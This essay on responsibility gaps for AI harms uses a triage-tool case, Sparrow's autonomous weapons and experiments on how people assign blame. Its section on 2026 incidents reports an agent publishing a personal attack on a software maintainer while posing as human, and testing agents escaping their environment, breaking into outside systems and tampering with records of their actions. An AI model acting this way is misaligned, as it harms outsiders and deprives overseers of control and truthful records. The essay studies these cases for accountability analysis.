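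Matthias concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that the traditional ways of assigning responsibility cannot close. But there are options in between, such as using a machine only for the kinds of cases it has been tested on. He also treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of the paper, which makes the gap look harder to close than it is, since lawmakers can close at least the legal part.

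In a footnote to the elevator example, Matthias grants that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the system without properly advertising its dangers. He calls this a different point and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. The concession is bigger than he suggests, because people who blame a manufacturer think that it should have tested the product more, warned the owner of the building, or not sold it. They seldom think that it steered the elevator past the 34th floor. The software firm in the triage case advertised a miss rate of 5.8 per cent and didn't mention the 40 per cent rate for patients with atypical symptoms. Its inability to predict what the tool would do with one woman's record has no bearing on that omission.

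Much of the unpredictability that Matthias describes comes from machines that keep learning while people use them. They have to try things out, so some errors are normal. By contrast, the weights of most of today's language models stay fixed between releases, and a developer can test the exact version it is about to release. But the models' particular outputs are still hard to predict, so the premise about prediction remains plausible.

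### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes a similar argument about weapons and draws a stronger conclusion. He imagines an aircraft, flown by a sophisticated AI system, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms and are trying to surrender. The system acts for reasons of its own, not because of a targeting error or confusion about orders. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or it may have wanted to frighten the soldiers who were watching. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when the pilot is an AI system.

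Sparrow argues that the programmers are to blame only if they were negligent. If they told the army that the system might attack the wrong targets, the army took on that risk. A system that learns from experience may also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, and he compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commanding officer ordered the system's deployment but did not choose the target, and the more the system really chooses for itself, the less fair it is to hold the officer responsible. The only remaining candidate is the machine, which Sparrow thinks nobody can punish.

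Sparrow argues that a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death. He says that killing people when no one can be held responsible treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why they died. He concludes that it would be unethical to use autonomous weapons in war. Matthias, by contrast, had assumed that society would keep using learning machines and would have to find a way to deal with the responsibility gap.

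The argument applies to fewer machines than its title suggests. Sparrow accepts that if a weapon is autonomous only in the sense that nobody can reliably predict what it will do, using it is like firing long-range artillery. Shells sometimes land in the wrong place, and the officer who decided to fire remains responsible for the people they kill. He thinks future weapons will have a stronger autonomy and act on their own goals, but he admits that the sense in which such a machine "could" choose a different target remains somewhat mysterious. The triage tool has nothing like this stronger autonomy, so by his account a hospital that uses it is in much the same position as the artillery officer.

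Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Children make decisions that their commanders do not control, yet they can't fully understand the moral side of what they do, or how a punishment relates to their crime. Sparrow says that when a child army kills civilians, nobody is responsible. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook on AI, uses the same example but concludes that the officer who armed the child is responsible. This conclusion is much easier to accept. Few people would excuse the officer on the grounds that a ten-year-old chose the target, because the officer gave a gun to someone he knew he could not control.

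### Tracing blame to the decision to use a machine

The verdict on the officer is an example of tracing. Tracing a harm means looking for an earlier time when the person had control and knew, or should have known, that this kind of harm might follow. If the person acted wrongly then, and that act led to the harm, they can deserve blame for the harm too, even if they had no control when it happened.

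*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and badly injures a cyclist. The driver cannot control the car during the seizure and does not know beforehand that one will happen on that journey. But the driver knows the risk, is able to weigh it, and decides to drive. According to the chapter, this is enough to make the driver a candidate for blame or punishment, even if no punishment turns out to be appropriate. The chapter applies the same reasoning to a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and a person who travels in a self-driving car. They cannot know when or where an accident will happen, but they know, or should know, what kinds of accident are possible.

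The chapter treats the user as the most obvious person to hold responsible. This fits the commander and the car owner, because each decided to use the machine. In a hospital, however, managers buy the triage tool and the nurse works with what they bought. If we trace the woman's death back through the nurse, we may find that the nurse's only relevant choice was to come to work that night. Tracing has to end at someone who had a real choice about the risk, usually the deployer or one of the developers.

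The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich defends a related view about weapons. According to Oimann and Tollon's *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, he argues that a commander who lacks control over a particular harm still controls the risk of it. The commander can't determine which people an autonomous weapon will attack, but does decide whether to send a weapon that might attack the wrong ones. This exposes a gap in the original argument, which concludes that people are not to blame for the harm because, by its second premise, they can't control a machine's particular acts. That follows only if blame for a harm always requires control over the particular act that caused it, and the case of the driver with epilepsy shows that it doesn't.

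### A hundred missed emergencies

Suppose a group of hospitals uses a triage tool on 200,000 patients a year, and that for one patient in every 2,000 the tool rates a real emergency as not urgent. The expected number of missed emergencies is

200,000 × 1/2,000 = 100 a year.

If the misses are independent, the yearly number will fall between about 80 and 120 in roughly 95 years out of 100, and the chance of a year without any is practically zero. Yet each patient's risk is only 0.05 per cent, and on 1 January nobody can identify any of the hundred or so patients who will be affected.

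Matthias dismisses figures of this kind in a footnote. He imagines that 97 per cent of elevators operate within one per cent of their best performance, and replies that this is no guarantee against errors and so does not help settle who is responsible. A statistic does guarantee nothing about the next patient, but the driver with epilepsy had no guarantee either way, and a manager who knows that a decision will lead to about a hundred missed emergencies can hardly say she had no idea it would hurt anyone.

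Nurses working without the tool would miss some emergencies too, so the managers' responsibility depends on how the tool compares with the alternatives. If nurses would miss one in 1,000, or 200 a year, the tool prevents about 100 missed emergencies a year. If they would miss only one in 4,000, or 50 a year, it adds about 50. It is therefore fair to ask the managers whether they made this comparison before they bought the tool.

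They also have to answer for which kinds of patients the tool misses. If 70 of the 100 missed patients are women with nausea and no chest pain, the hospitals can send such patients straight to a doctor, whatever the tool's result. They can do this without predicting which individual women the tool will miss.

Or suppose that a nurse could telephone everyone the hospitals had sent home, and that the calls would catch 30 of the 100 emergencies in time. If the managers knew this and turned down the calls for no good reason, they would be to blame for harm to about 30 people a year. None of the hundred families could show that their relative was one of the 30, since each could say only that a call would have had a 30 per cent chance of helping. So there can be clear blame for a number of harms even when no one can connect it to a particular victim. (How courts deal with this is a matter for the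 law of negligence.)

If the managers did all this well, they are probably not to blame for the misses that remain. This is the most serious objection to Himmelreich and to the Cambridge chapter. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Are we heading towards a post-responsibility era* (2022) points out that a person who decides to risk a bad outcome may not be truly responsible for it if the decision was justified and neither negligent nor reckless. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, give the example of a traveller who knows that muggers sometimes attack tourists, takes sensible precautions and gets mugged anyway. Knowing about the risk does not make the traveller responsible for the mugging.

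A careful driver who hits a child who has run out from between two parked cars is a better example than the traveller, who risks only her own safety and has a mugger to take the blame. Every driver knows that such accidents happen, and we do not usually blame drivers who were going slowly and paying attention, but we do expect them to stop, explain what happened and speak to the parents. Similarly, the managers of a well-run hospital owe the hundred families an account of why they used the tool and what they did to limit the harm, even if they did nothing wrong. Himmelreich's argument is a convincing case that people must answer for the risks they take, but blaming them also requires showing that the risk was a bad one to take.

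Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp propose that if the risk from a machine is below a tolerable level, the remaining harms count as accidents. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object that an employee who makes far fewer mistakes than average is still responsible when he does something wrong. However, a triage tool cannot do wrong in the way an employee can, so the comparison concerns the managers. If they have halved the number of missed emergencies, it is hard to say what they did wrong. But calling the remaining misses accidents could discourage people from investigating them, even though the next one may show that the risk has grown or that a cheap precaution is available.

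### Where the calculation fails

The calculation works only if someone knows the error rate. If the true rate is one in 2,000, a firm that tests its tool on 1,000 patients has about a 61 per cent chance of seeing no misses. It would need to test about 6,000 patients to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. The firm may therefore sincerely believe that its tool is safer than it is. Whether this excuses the firm depends on whether it could reasonably have run a larger test or followed up patients after release. The same standard applies to a hospital that never asked how large the test was.

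*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter about military AI, argues that any accountability gap results from a deliberate or negligent choice by institutions and is not inherent in the technology. This is true when a product went untested, and in many cases where a warning went unread. But the claim goes too far if it covers all harms, because it assumes that a careful institution could always have found out what would go wrong.

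An error rate also covers only the failures that somebody thought to count. Suppose a hospital measures missed emergencies, and a new version of the tool begins adding results to patients' notes from tests that nobody ordered, and doctors believe them. The known rate of one in 2,000 would not include these errors. Likewise, a known rate of wrong answers would not have covered what AI agents did in July 2026, when they broke out of OpenAI's test environment.

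On the stricter view of foresight, the people who released such a system are to blame only if they foresaw roughly this sort of event, so the first developer to encounter a new kind of behaviour may have a real excuse. That excuse does not last long, because other developers ought to know about an incident once it is public. A gap of this sort therefore shrinks as people report what went wrong.

Other harms would escape any reasonable test. Imagine that one patient in ten million has an unusual combination of medicines and symptoms that makes the tool give a dangerous rating. Hospitals that see 200,000 patients a year would meet such a patient about once in 50 years. No tester could realistically run enough cases to rule out a failure that rare. Suppose also that nothing known about the tool hinted at the problem. The managers knew that the tool could err, as any instrument can, but they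 had made no earlier decision about this danger to which anyone could trace the blame. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* denies that a lack of control creates a responsibility gap, but accepts that there may be one where no one could have foreseen the consequences.

### Whether the machine could bear the blame

The argument would also fail if people could blame the machine. Sparrow notes that an army could dock an intelligent weapon's wages, lock it up, damage it or destroy it. But he thinks none of this would be punishment unless the machine suffered in a way that mattered morally. If the army then discovered that another machine had dropped the bomb, it would have to feel that it had seriously wronged the first machine and owed it compensation. Sparrow doubts that machines will ever meet this condition. If they did, he adds, sending them to war would no longer spare our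 soldiers, because the machines would be soldiers too.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* agrees that it would be absurd to hold today's systems responsible, because praise and blame cannot affect them, physically or mentally. It adds that being able to feel is not enough for moral responsibility, since a dog feels pain but people do not hold it morally responsible for knocking over a vase with its tail. For the more distant future, the chapter offers a thought experiment in which a scientist replaces a person's cells one by one with microchips that do the same work. If the person could still feel pain at the end, it would be rash to say that no machine ever could.

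Some people think that punishment does not require suffering. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues for punishing robots that cause harm. The philosopher Daniel Tigard, whom Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke quote, grants that artificial agents cannot suffer as people do but thinks that they should still face consequences for harmful behaviour and learn from them, in a kind of reinforcement learning. But correcting a system need not mean blaming it. A firm should retrain a triage tool that has missed a heart attack, just as it should recalibrate a thermometer that reads two degrees too low, and recalibrating a thermometer does not involve blame.

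To blame someone is to ask them to see that they did wrong, and they can accept this, dispute it, feel guilty, apologise or change. The objection that machines can't take part in this was simpler when machines could not discuss morality. Current language models can give moral reasons, criticise their own output and write an apology, so the objection now depends on whether the model understands any of this and whether anything is at stake for it. It is also unclear what we would be blaming. The program processed the dead woman's record in a few seconds, and unless the product stores a memory of it, nothing remains of that run. The firm may have replaced that version of the model by the time of the inquest.

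In a 2021 paper, Christian List compares AI systems with group agents such as companies. A company can pursue goals and make decisions that are not simply those of any one member, and many people are willing to hold the company itself responsible. List tentatively argues that an AI system could also qualify as a responsible agent if it met certain conditions, including being able to make moral judgements and act on them. He suggests that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can function as moral agents or if some arrangement transfers liability to someone else. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke reply that nothing suggests that computer systems are, or soon will be, genuine moral agents, and that a theory about future machines does not close today's responsibility gaps.

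List's comparison may be more useful for what it implies about companies. A software firm is made up of people who can understand an accusation, discuss it and change the firm's policies. If it makes sense to blame a group at all, the firm can deserve blame for releasing a poorly tested tool even where no single employee does. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues similarly that the supposed AI gap is really one of two older problems, in which either many individuals each contributed a part or a collective agent is responsible. Blaming firms would not remove every gap, since a firm as a whole may also have been unable to foresee a harm, but we should look at the organisation before concluding that no one is to blame.

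Hyungrae Noh, a philosopher at Pusan National University, argues that people and AI systems should share responsibility. According to EMSNow's *Pusan National University Study Reveals Need for a Shared Responsibility*, this is because traditional ethical frameworks cannot explain who is responsible when the system lacks consciousness and free will and the people involved cannot predict the harm. It is hard to say what the system's share would be. It could mean that engineers should build systems that help to detect and correct their own errors, which is a sensible demand. But if it means that engineers deserve less blame because the system carries some, part of the blame falls on something that cannot feel it or answer for it, and that part of the responsibility gap remains.

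*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) leaves open what an AI system really is and treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate. A society could then make an AI system subject to penalties without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious. The paper's model is maritime law, under which people can sue a ship itself and a court can arrest it, because the owner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies. If the owner does not appear and pay, the court can sell the ship.

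Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then causes harm, a court could seize its funds or shut down its software. They doubt that requiring every agent to have a human owner would be enough, since owners die or hide. Their proposal could help compensate victims and stop the agent, but it would still leave no one to blame. Courts arrest ships partly because the owners want them back, and an agent without an owner leaves no one to pressure in this way. Where the developers and deployers are known, as in the triage case, giving the tool legal personhood could make things worse, because the defendant would be a tool with no money of its own instead of a firm that has some.

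Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke propose the reverse. On their view, only someone who can respect other people's rights, and accept blame for violating them, has a right to act freely in society. A machine cannot, so it acts only on a right that its user lends it. The user is therefore responsible before the machine does anything. This rule is clear for the owner of a self-driving car, but it would be unfair to a nurse whose employer tells her to use a triage tool, unless the hospital counts as the user. It also seems to blame users for harms that no one could have foreseen, which is the injustice Matthias set out to avoid.

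### Whether blame depends on our practices

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that technology does not create a responsibility gap, though both those who fear the gap and those who hope to bridge it assume it does. In his view, responsibility is a flexible practice with several forms. People can blame someone, ask for reasons or judge someone's character, and they adapt these responses to new situations. A new kind of machine may therefore complicate the practice without creating a gap.

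Oimann and Tollon trace much of the disagreement to an older dispute about what makes a person responsible. On one view, people are responsible because of facts about them, such as what they knew and controlled, and blame is appropriate only if it fits those facts. The other view goes back to P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment". On this view, our practice of holding one another responsible, including the resentment and gratitude we feel, determines who is responsible. Sparrow and Himmelreich both take the first view, so they can argue about how much control a commander has. Tigard takes the second. Oimann and Tollon found no one who combines the second view with a belief in the gap, and they note that the two sides hardly engage with each other's work.

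The best reply to Tigard is that whole communities can blame the wrong people. Oimann and Tollon give the example of a society that starts to hold young children morally responsible, which would not make the children responsible. Similarly, if hospitals routinely blamed the nurse when a triage tool failed, that would not make her guilty. Defenders of the practice-based view can answer that a reaction must also be fitting, meaning that there is the right kind of reason for it. But the natural reason to blame the nurse would be that she could have known better and done otherwise, which brings back the conditions of knowledge and control that Matthias started from.

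Tigard is still right that much responsibility remains when no one can be blamed. The family can ask the hospital for its reasons even if no one there is culpable. In *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, Khomkhunsorn (2025) goes further and argues that AI creates gaps in accountability and active responsibility but no culpability gap. This seems right for most failures of ordinary products, but it is too strong for harms that no one could have foreseen.

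### The harms that leave no one to blame

The argument therefore fails as a general claim about opaque or learning systems, but it holds when a system that people had good reason to use causes harm that no reasonable test or warning would have revealed. It also holds when a new kind of behaviour first appears, provided that the developers had looked for dangers as carefully as the stakes required. As systems act for longer on their own and in more varied settings, they will encounter more untested situations, so such cases could become more common even if developers become more careful. An agent whose owner is dead or untraceable is a different case, because someone may have been at fault for releasing it and the problem is finding that person.

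Sparrow's example shows why people may resist treating a harm no one could foresee as an accident, like storm damage. The bombing of the surrendering soldiers looks like a crime, and would be one if a human pilot had done it, so the relatives will want a culprit in a way that storm victims do not. Whether it is bad to leave that wish unsatisfied is a separate question. The missed emergencies involve a different risk, because the managers knew that harm would come and may have been right to accept it. If they were, nobody is to blame for the remaining misses because the managers chose well, and they can be asked to prove that they did.

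The triage case fits none of these groups. Doctors already knew that some women have heart attacks without strong chest pain, and the firm could have counted such patients separately. The woman's death was therefore a foreseeable result of decisions people made months earlier, even though nobody could have predicted that the tool would fail her in particular. Which of those people should have done the counting is still unsettled, and some philosophers think such cases have too many responsible people rather than too few.

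## Many contributors and misplaced blame

The data company, the software firm, the hospital and the laboratory could each have acted on the triage tool's weakness before the woman died, but each could assume that doing so was someone else's job.

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson used the phrase "the problem of many hands" for the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people contribute. He was writing about government, where so many officials shape a policy that none of them may seem to have made it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum brought the idea to computing in 1996 and listed three further barriers to accountability. People accept bugs as normal, they blame the computer, and software companies own their products without accepting liability for them.

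### How machine learning changes the four barriers

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revisits the barriers for machine learning. Ordinary software already had the problem of many hands, because separate teams wrote separate parts and the parts depended on other companies' programs. Machine learning adds people who define the task, choose the data, train many versions of a model, keep the one that scores best and monitor it in use. A bias can enter with the data and grow when developers select the final version. Many firms also start from a general-purpose model that another company trained, which is itself the work of many hands. If that company never explained what its model was suitable for, it may share the blame for a bad use of it. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless regard tracing a harm through these stages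 as a solvable technical problem, though it depends heavily on the records developers keep.

Programmers have long described bugs as inevitable, but better debugging tools can make some of them avoidable, so a mistake that was once excusable becomes careless. The claim that errors are inevitable is more plausible in machine learning, where some errors come with the method. Developers distrust a model with a perfect score because it has probably fitted its training examples too closely and will do badly on new ones. The firm in the triage case could therefore say that missing the woman who died was one of the errors everyone expected.

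Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet for a shooting. Machine learning lets developers shift blame more subtly, to an error rate. Cooper and colleagues imagine a tumour detector that is 94 per cent accurate in use, just as its engineers advertised. The engineers can excuse every wrong diagnosis by saying the system is performing as promised, even though people chose to release it with that margin of error. If a patient rejects this excuse, the engineers can call the individual diagnosis a bug, and if the patient rejects that too, they can return to the overall figure. The triage firm could do the same with its advertised miss rate of 5.8 per cent.

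Companies still disclaim liability in their terms of service, as they did in the 1990s. Some now also deny independent auditors access, citing trade secrecy, or blame users for misusing a product whose design or marketing misled them. Cooper and colleagues give the example of Tesla and accidents involving its Autopilot.

These barriers can change. Many researchers have come to see correcting discriminatory outputs as part of their work, though they could have dismissed these outputs as bugs or as an unavoidable result of learning from biased data. Developers who ignore the problem now have a harder time excusing themselves. This has not yet happened for most other kinds of error.

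### Too many responsible people

The philosopher Maximilian Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that when AI causes harm, too many people are responsible, rather than too few as is usually feared. The difficulty, he argues, lies in dealing with them all. He uses "responsibility" to mean answerability, which means that others can reasonably ask a person to justify what they did, and the people harmed are often entitled to an answer. In his view, someone is answerable for a harm, even without being at fault, if they caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm.

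Kiener's model is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who kills a child through sheer bad luck. If the driver dismissed the death as nothing to do with him, he would show the parents further disrespect. Kiener supports this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to do what it required. A parent who cannot take the children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. Similarly, the driver's reason to keep pedestrians safe becomes a reason to answer to the parents.

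According to Kiener, the engineers, testers, regulators, designers and users of an AI system are in a similar position, because each contributes and has some duty to guard against harm. He adopts Michael Zimmerman's view that one person's responsibility does not reduce another's. If two people each do enough to cause a crash, both are fully responsible for it, and neither can use the other as an excuse. But someone whose faulty backup system would have caused the crash a moment later is not responsible for it, because that system was never used.

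In the triage case, the theory covers the hospital, the nurse, the software firm and the data company. It leaves out the earlier patients, whose records contributed to the error but who had no duty to prevent missed heart attacks. The laboratory is harder to place because Kiener assumes that everyone who develops or uses AI shares a general duty to guard against its normal risks, and a laboratory that never considered hospitals might dispute that assumption.

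Some critics will say that being answerable without fault is not real responsibility, or that people who worry about a responsibility gap are worried about blame. Kiener replies that if people reliably answered for the harms they contributed to, it is unclear why anyone would also need to be blamed, unless the answers revealed a fault. Matthias's argument still holds for truly unforeseeable harms, since many people can owe an explanation when nobody deserves blame.

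A more practical objection is that responsibility shared so widely may be enforced against no one. Kiener accepts this and presents it as a dilemma, since nobody has the means to hold every contributor answerable, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. The first half seems less serious when organisations answer, because the family would have to question four of them rather than several hundred engineers. The choice of whom to question first need not be arbitrary either. Kiener allows that people who are more responsible may have a stronger duty to answer, but he gives no way to measure how responsible someone is.

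### Measuring a contribution

The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a measure. It depends on how many other things would have had to be different before a given contribution decided the outcome. If the smallest such number is *k*, the contributor's degree of responsibility is

1/(*k* + 1).

Anything that was not a cause of the outcome gets zero.

Suppose a candidate wins a vote 11–0. If one supporter had switched sides, the candidate would still have won 10–1. But if five others had switched, the score would have been 6–5, and this supporter's vote would have decided the result. So *k* is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, any of the six winning voters could have reversed the result alone, so *k* is 0 and each one's degree of responsibility is 1. For the five who voted for the loser, it is 0.

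Now suppose the triage firm had bought records from four suppliers, all four sets under-reported the same symptoms, and any one set was enough to produce the error. Correcting one supplier's records would not have prevented the error unless someone had also corrected the other three, so *k* is 3 and each supplier has a degree of 1/4. If the error had needed all four faulty sets, correcting any one would have prevented it, and each supplier would have a degree of 1.

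| Case | *k* | Degree for each contributor | Sum of the degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–0 vote | 5 | 1/6 | 11/6 |
| 6–5 vote (winning side) | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Four sources, each sufficient | 3 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Four sources, all needed | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The sums show that the degrees are not shares of a fixed total, which fits Zimmerman's point about the pie. But the measure also conflicts with his view, because if a fifth supplier had sold equally faulty records, everyone's degree would fall to 1/5. A careless supplier would then look less responsible because its competitors were careless too. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that American courts often reject this kind of reduction and suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

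The basic measure also ignores the size of a contribution. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes an election in which one voter has a single vote and another has 1,000. The voter with a single vote still has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, provided that the other voter can split the 1,000 votes. Chockler and Halpern show how to add weights, which would let a supplier of a million records count for more than a supplier of ten thousand.

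Knowledge is missing too, so they define a separate degree of blame. It is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given what they believed before acting:

degree of blame = the sum, over every situation the person thought possible, of (its probability × the degree of responsibility in it).

"Responsibility and Blame: A Structural-Model Approach" gives the example of ten marksmen who fire at a prisoner. Only one rifle has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The man who fired the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the other nine have 0. But if each man thought all the rifles were equally likely to hold the bullet, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

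A supplier might have thought there was a 10 per cent chance that it alone had faulty records, a 20 per cent chance that all four suppliers did, and a 70 per cent chance that its own were sound. Its degree of blame would be 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/4, or 0.15. But perhaps it should have checked its records, which would have shown that they were faulty. If it then thought it equally likely that it alone had faulty records or that all four suppliers did, its degree of blame would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/4, or about 0.63. The formula can't determine which set of beliefs to use, and the family and the supplier would argue about that choice.

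Neither number accounts for duty or fault. A company that sold its records as complete and a public archive that gave its records away with a clear warning would each have a degree of responsibility of 1/4. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that they leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, both of which matter morally. The measure is useful for finding the people whose action alone would have prevented a harm, but someone still has to decide which of them ought to have acted.

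### When the nearest person takes the blame

In practice, blame often falls on whoever was closest to the accident. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person can take the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had limited control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Here, blaming the person harms them and protects the technology's reputation.

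One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which early headlines blamed on human error. The operators made things worse by shutting off emergency pumps. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the reading they relied on instead was misleading. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite knowing for weeks about a recurring fault.

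Elish does not think this always happens. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the blame went to the manufacturer. Those accidents came to light slowly, after months of inquiries, and the technicians could not see that the machine had malfunctioned. Operators are more likely to be blamed after a sudden, public accident in which they appear to have had a chance to intervene. The nurse in the triage case is vulnerable to blame in this way because she saw the patient and could have overruled the tool.

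On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, notes that the road was dry and the street lights were on. Bus and Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* quotes the board's finding that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. According to Elish, Volvo had built the car with safety features that would probably have stopped it in time, but they did not work while Uber's software was driving.

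A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video on a mobile device and did not see Herzberg in time. It also reports that less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each car to one, and that the unit running the tests had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

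Within days, the Tempe police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide the following year. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

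The driver was partly to blame, because her job was to watch the road, but the criminal case dealt only with her part. If an attentive driver, Volvo's braking system and better software would each have been enough to prevent the death, then each failure has a degree of responsibility of 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure. Two of those failures were Uber's. The company had also chosen to rely on one person to watch a system that seldom required her to step in, a task people are known to do badly.

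### Experiments on blame

But people do not always blame the nearest human. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies in Britain and the United States, with 50 participants in the first and about 160 in each of the others. Participants read a short story in which an AI system steals money by hacking into bank accounts. They rated each party's causal role and blame from 0 to 100, and how far it could have foreseen the result.

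Participants put more blame on whoever had chosen the crime. When the user told the AI to make money by hacking banks, the user's average blame rating was 87 and the AI's was 47. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, the AI's rating was 74 and the user's was 50. The ratings barely changed in a further version where the AI also chose the goal.

Another study swapped the roles, so the AI gave the orders and a person did the hacking. Participants rated a person who followed an explicit instruction to hack at 87 for blame, and an AI that did the same at 47. They also blamed a person who gave that instruction more than an AI that gave it. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as free to refuse and an AI as more bound by its orders.

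The fourth study added a developer, who had either ignored security tests that revealed the danger or skipped testing. Participants judged the developer's causal role to be large, and about the same in both versions. When the user had asked only for money, adding the developer lowered the ratings of the user, even though the user had left the AI unsupervised, but hardly affected those of the AI.

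In the last study, the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. Average blame for the user who had asked only for money fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done nothing different. Participants seem to have done something like dividing up a fixed amount of blame, though the researchers had not asked them to. If that holds outside the laboratory, a company could make its customers look less blameworthy just by describing its product as a team of agents.

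These judgements were about an invented bank theft, and the user in the story, unlike a nurse or a safety driver, had no professional duty to step in. That may be why the results differ from Elish's cases. The results still show how readily people blame an AI system, which cannot be held accountable, as much as or more than the people around it.

### Agents without an owner, and the testing incidents of 2026

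*No One to Blame*, from August 2026, goes further than Nissenbaum. It argues that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability impossible, however hard anyone tries. It calls this constitutive unaccountability. The study derives 20 conditions that undermine accountability from 15 academic papers and a new analysis of 27 interviews with technical, legal and other AI professionals, recorded for a broader project. Some of these conditions extend the problem of many hands. For example, an AI agent can start other agents, so the number of contributors may grow while the system is running. Another condition appeared only in the interviews: people who build or operate AI systems may be unaware of the standards that apply to their work.

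The study tests its list of 20 conditions on a case involving OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. After a maintainer rejected it, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent presented itself online as human, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. OpenClaw's licence disclaims all liability. The study found 17 of the 20 conditions in this case.

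That count makes the case look more hopeless than it was. At least three of the conditions are about things the AI system itself lacks, such as legal personhood and the ability to understand consequences, so any current system would meet them, including a triage tool in a well-run hospital. The agent also had an operator all along. If its makers had required agents to carry a registration traceable to a person, the maintainer would have known whom to ask. *No One to Blame* itself accepts that new rules or incentives could remove most of its conditions, but no rule can make the agent answer in a person's place.

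In the testing incidents of 2026, by contrast, everyone knew which companies had developed the models. The published findings point to both human error and the models' conduct as causes. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had not deployed the monitoring that would have given it early warning, and its agents also tampered with the records of their actions.

The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 can be used to roughly separate the effect of the test conditions from that of the model's tendencies. People chose to run the tests with internet access and reduced safeguards, which made the harm possible. But in 34 of the 43 runs the model did not go beyond the test in this way, so the test conditions cannot fully explain the harm. The rest comes from some chance and from the tendencies of the model, which Anthropic trained.

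The institute should therefore answer for running tests that could reach outsiders, and Anthropic for how its model behaved when those tests reached them. OpenAI was both tester and developer, so it has to answer for both. The model did misbehave in each case, but saying only that would leave out the people who trained it and those who gave it the opportunity. The outsiders who were harmed had not agreed to take part in any test.

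## Human oversight of AI decisions

The nurse in the triage case could have overruled the tool. Hospitals, public agencies and armies often cite this kind of power as evidence that people remain in charge of AI systems, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. But a person who can overrule a system may have no realistic way of knowing when to do so. The decision then appears to be theirs, even though in practice it always follows the system's output.

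### Approving, monitoring and setting rules in advance

A hospital could require a nurse to approve every rating before it affects a patient. Engineers call this keeping a human "in the loop". The hospital could instead let the tool order the queue while a nurse watches the screen and steps in if something looks wrong, which puts the human "on the loop". Or its doctors could set rules before the tool rates anyone, such as sending every patient with nausea and exhaustion to a doctor whatever the rating.

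These arrangements place different demands on people. A nurse who approves ratings one by one needs time and her own evidence, such as what she sees when she looks at the patient. Otherwise, she can only repeat the tool's result. Someone who monitors a queue has to stay alert for hours when nothing goes wrong. Doctors who write rules can take their time and consult the test results, but they have to anticipate symptoms such as nausea. A hospital can combine all of these arrangements.

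How often a nurse overrules the tool is a poor measure of how well she oversees it. If she never overrules it, she may have checked every rating and found it sound, or she may have stopped checking. A hospital could find out which by mixing a few deliberately wrong ratings for invented patients into her queue. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to real X-rays.

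### Meaningful human control

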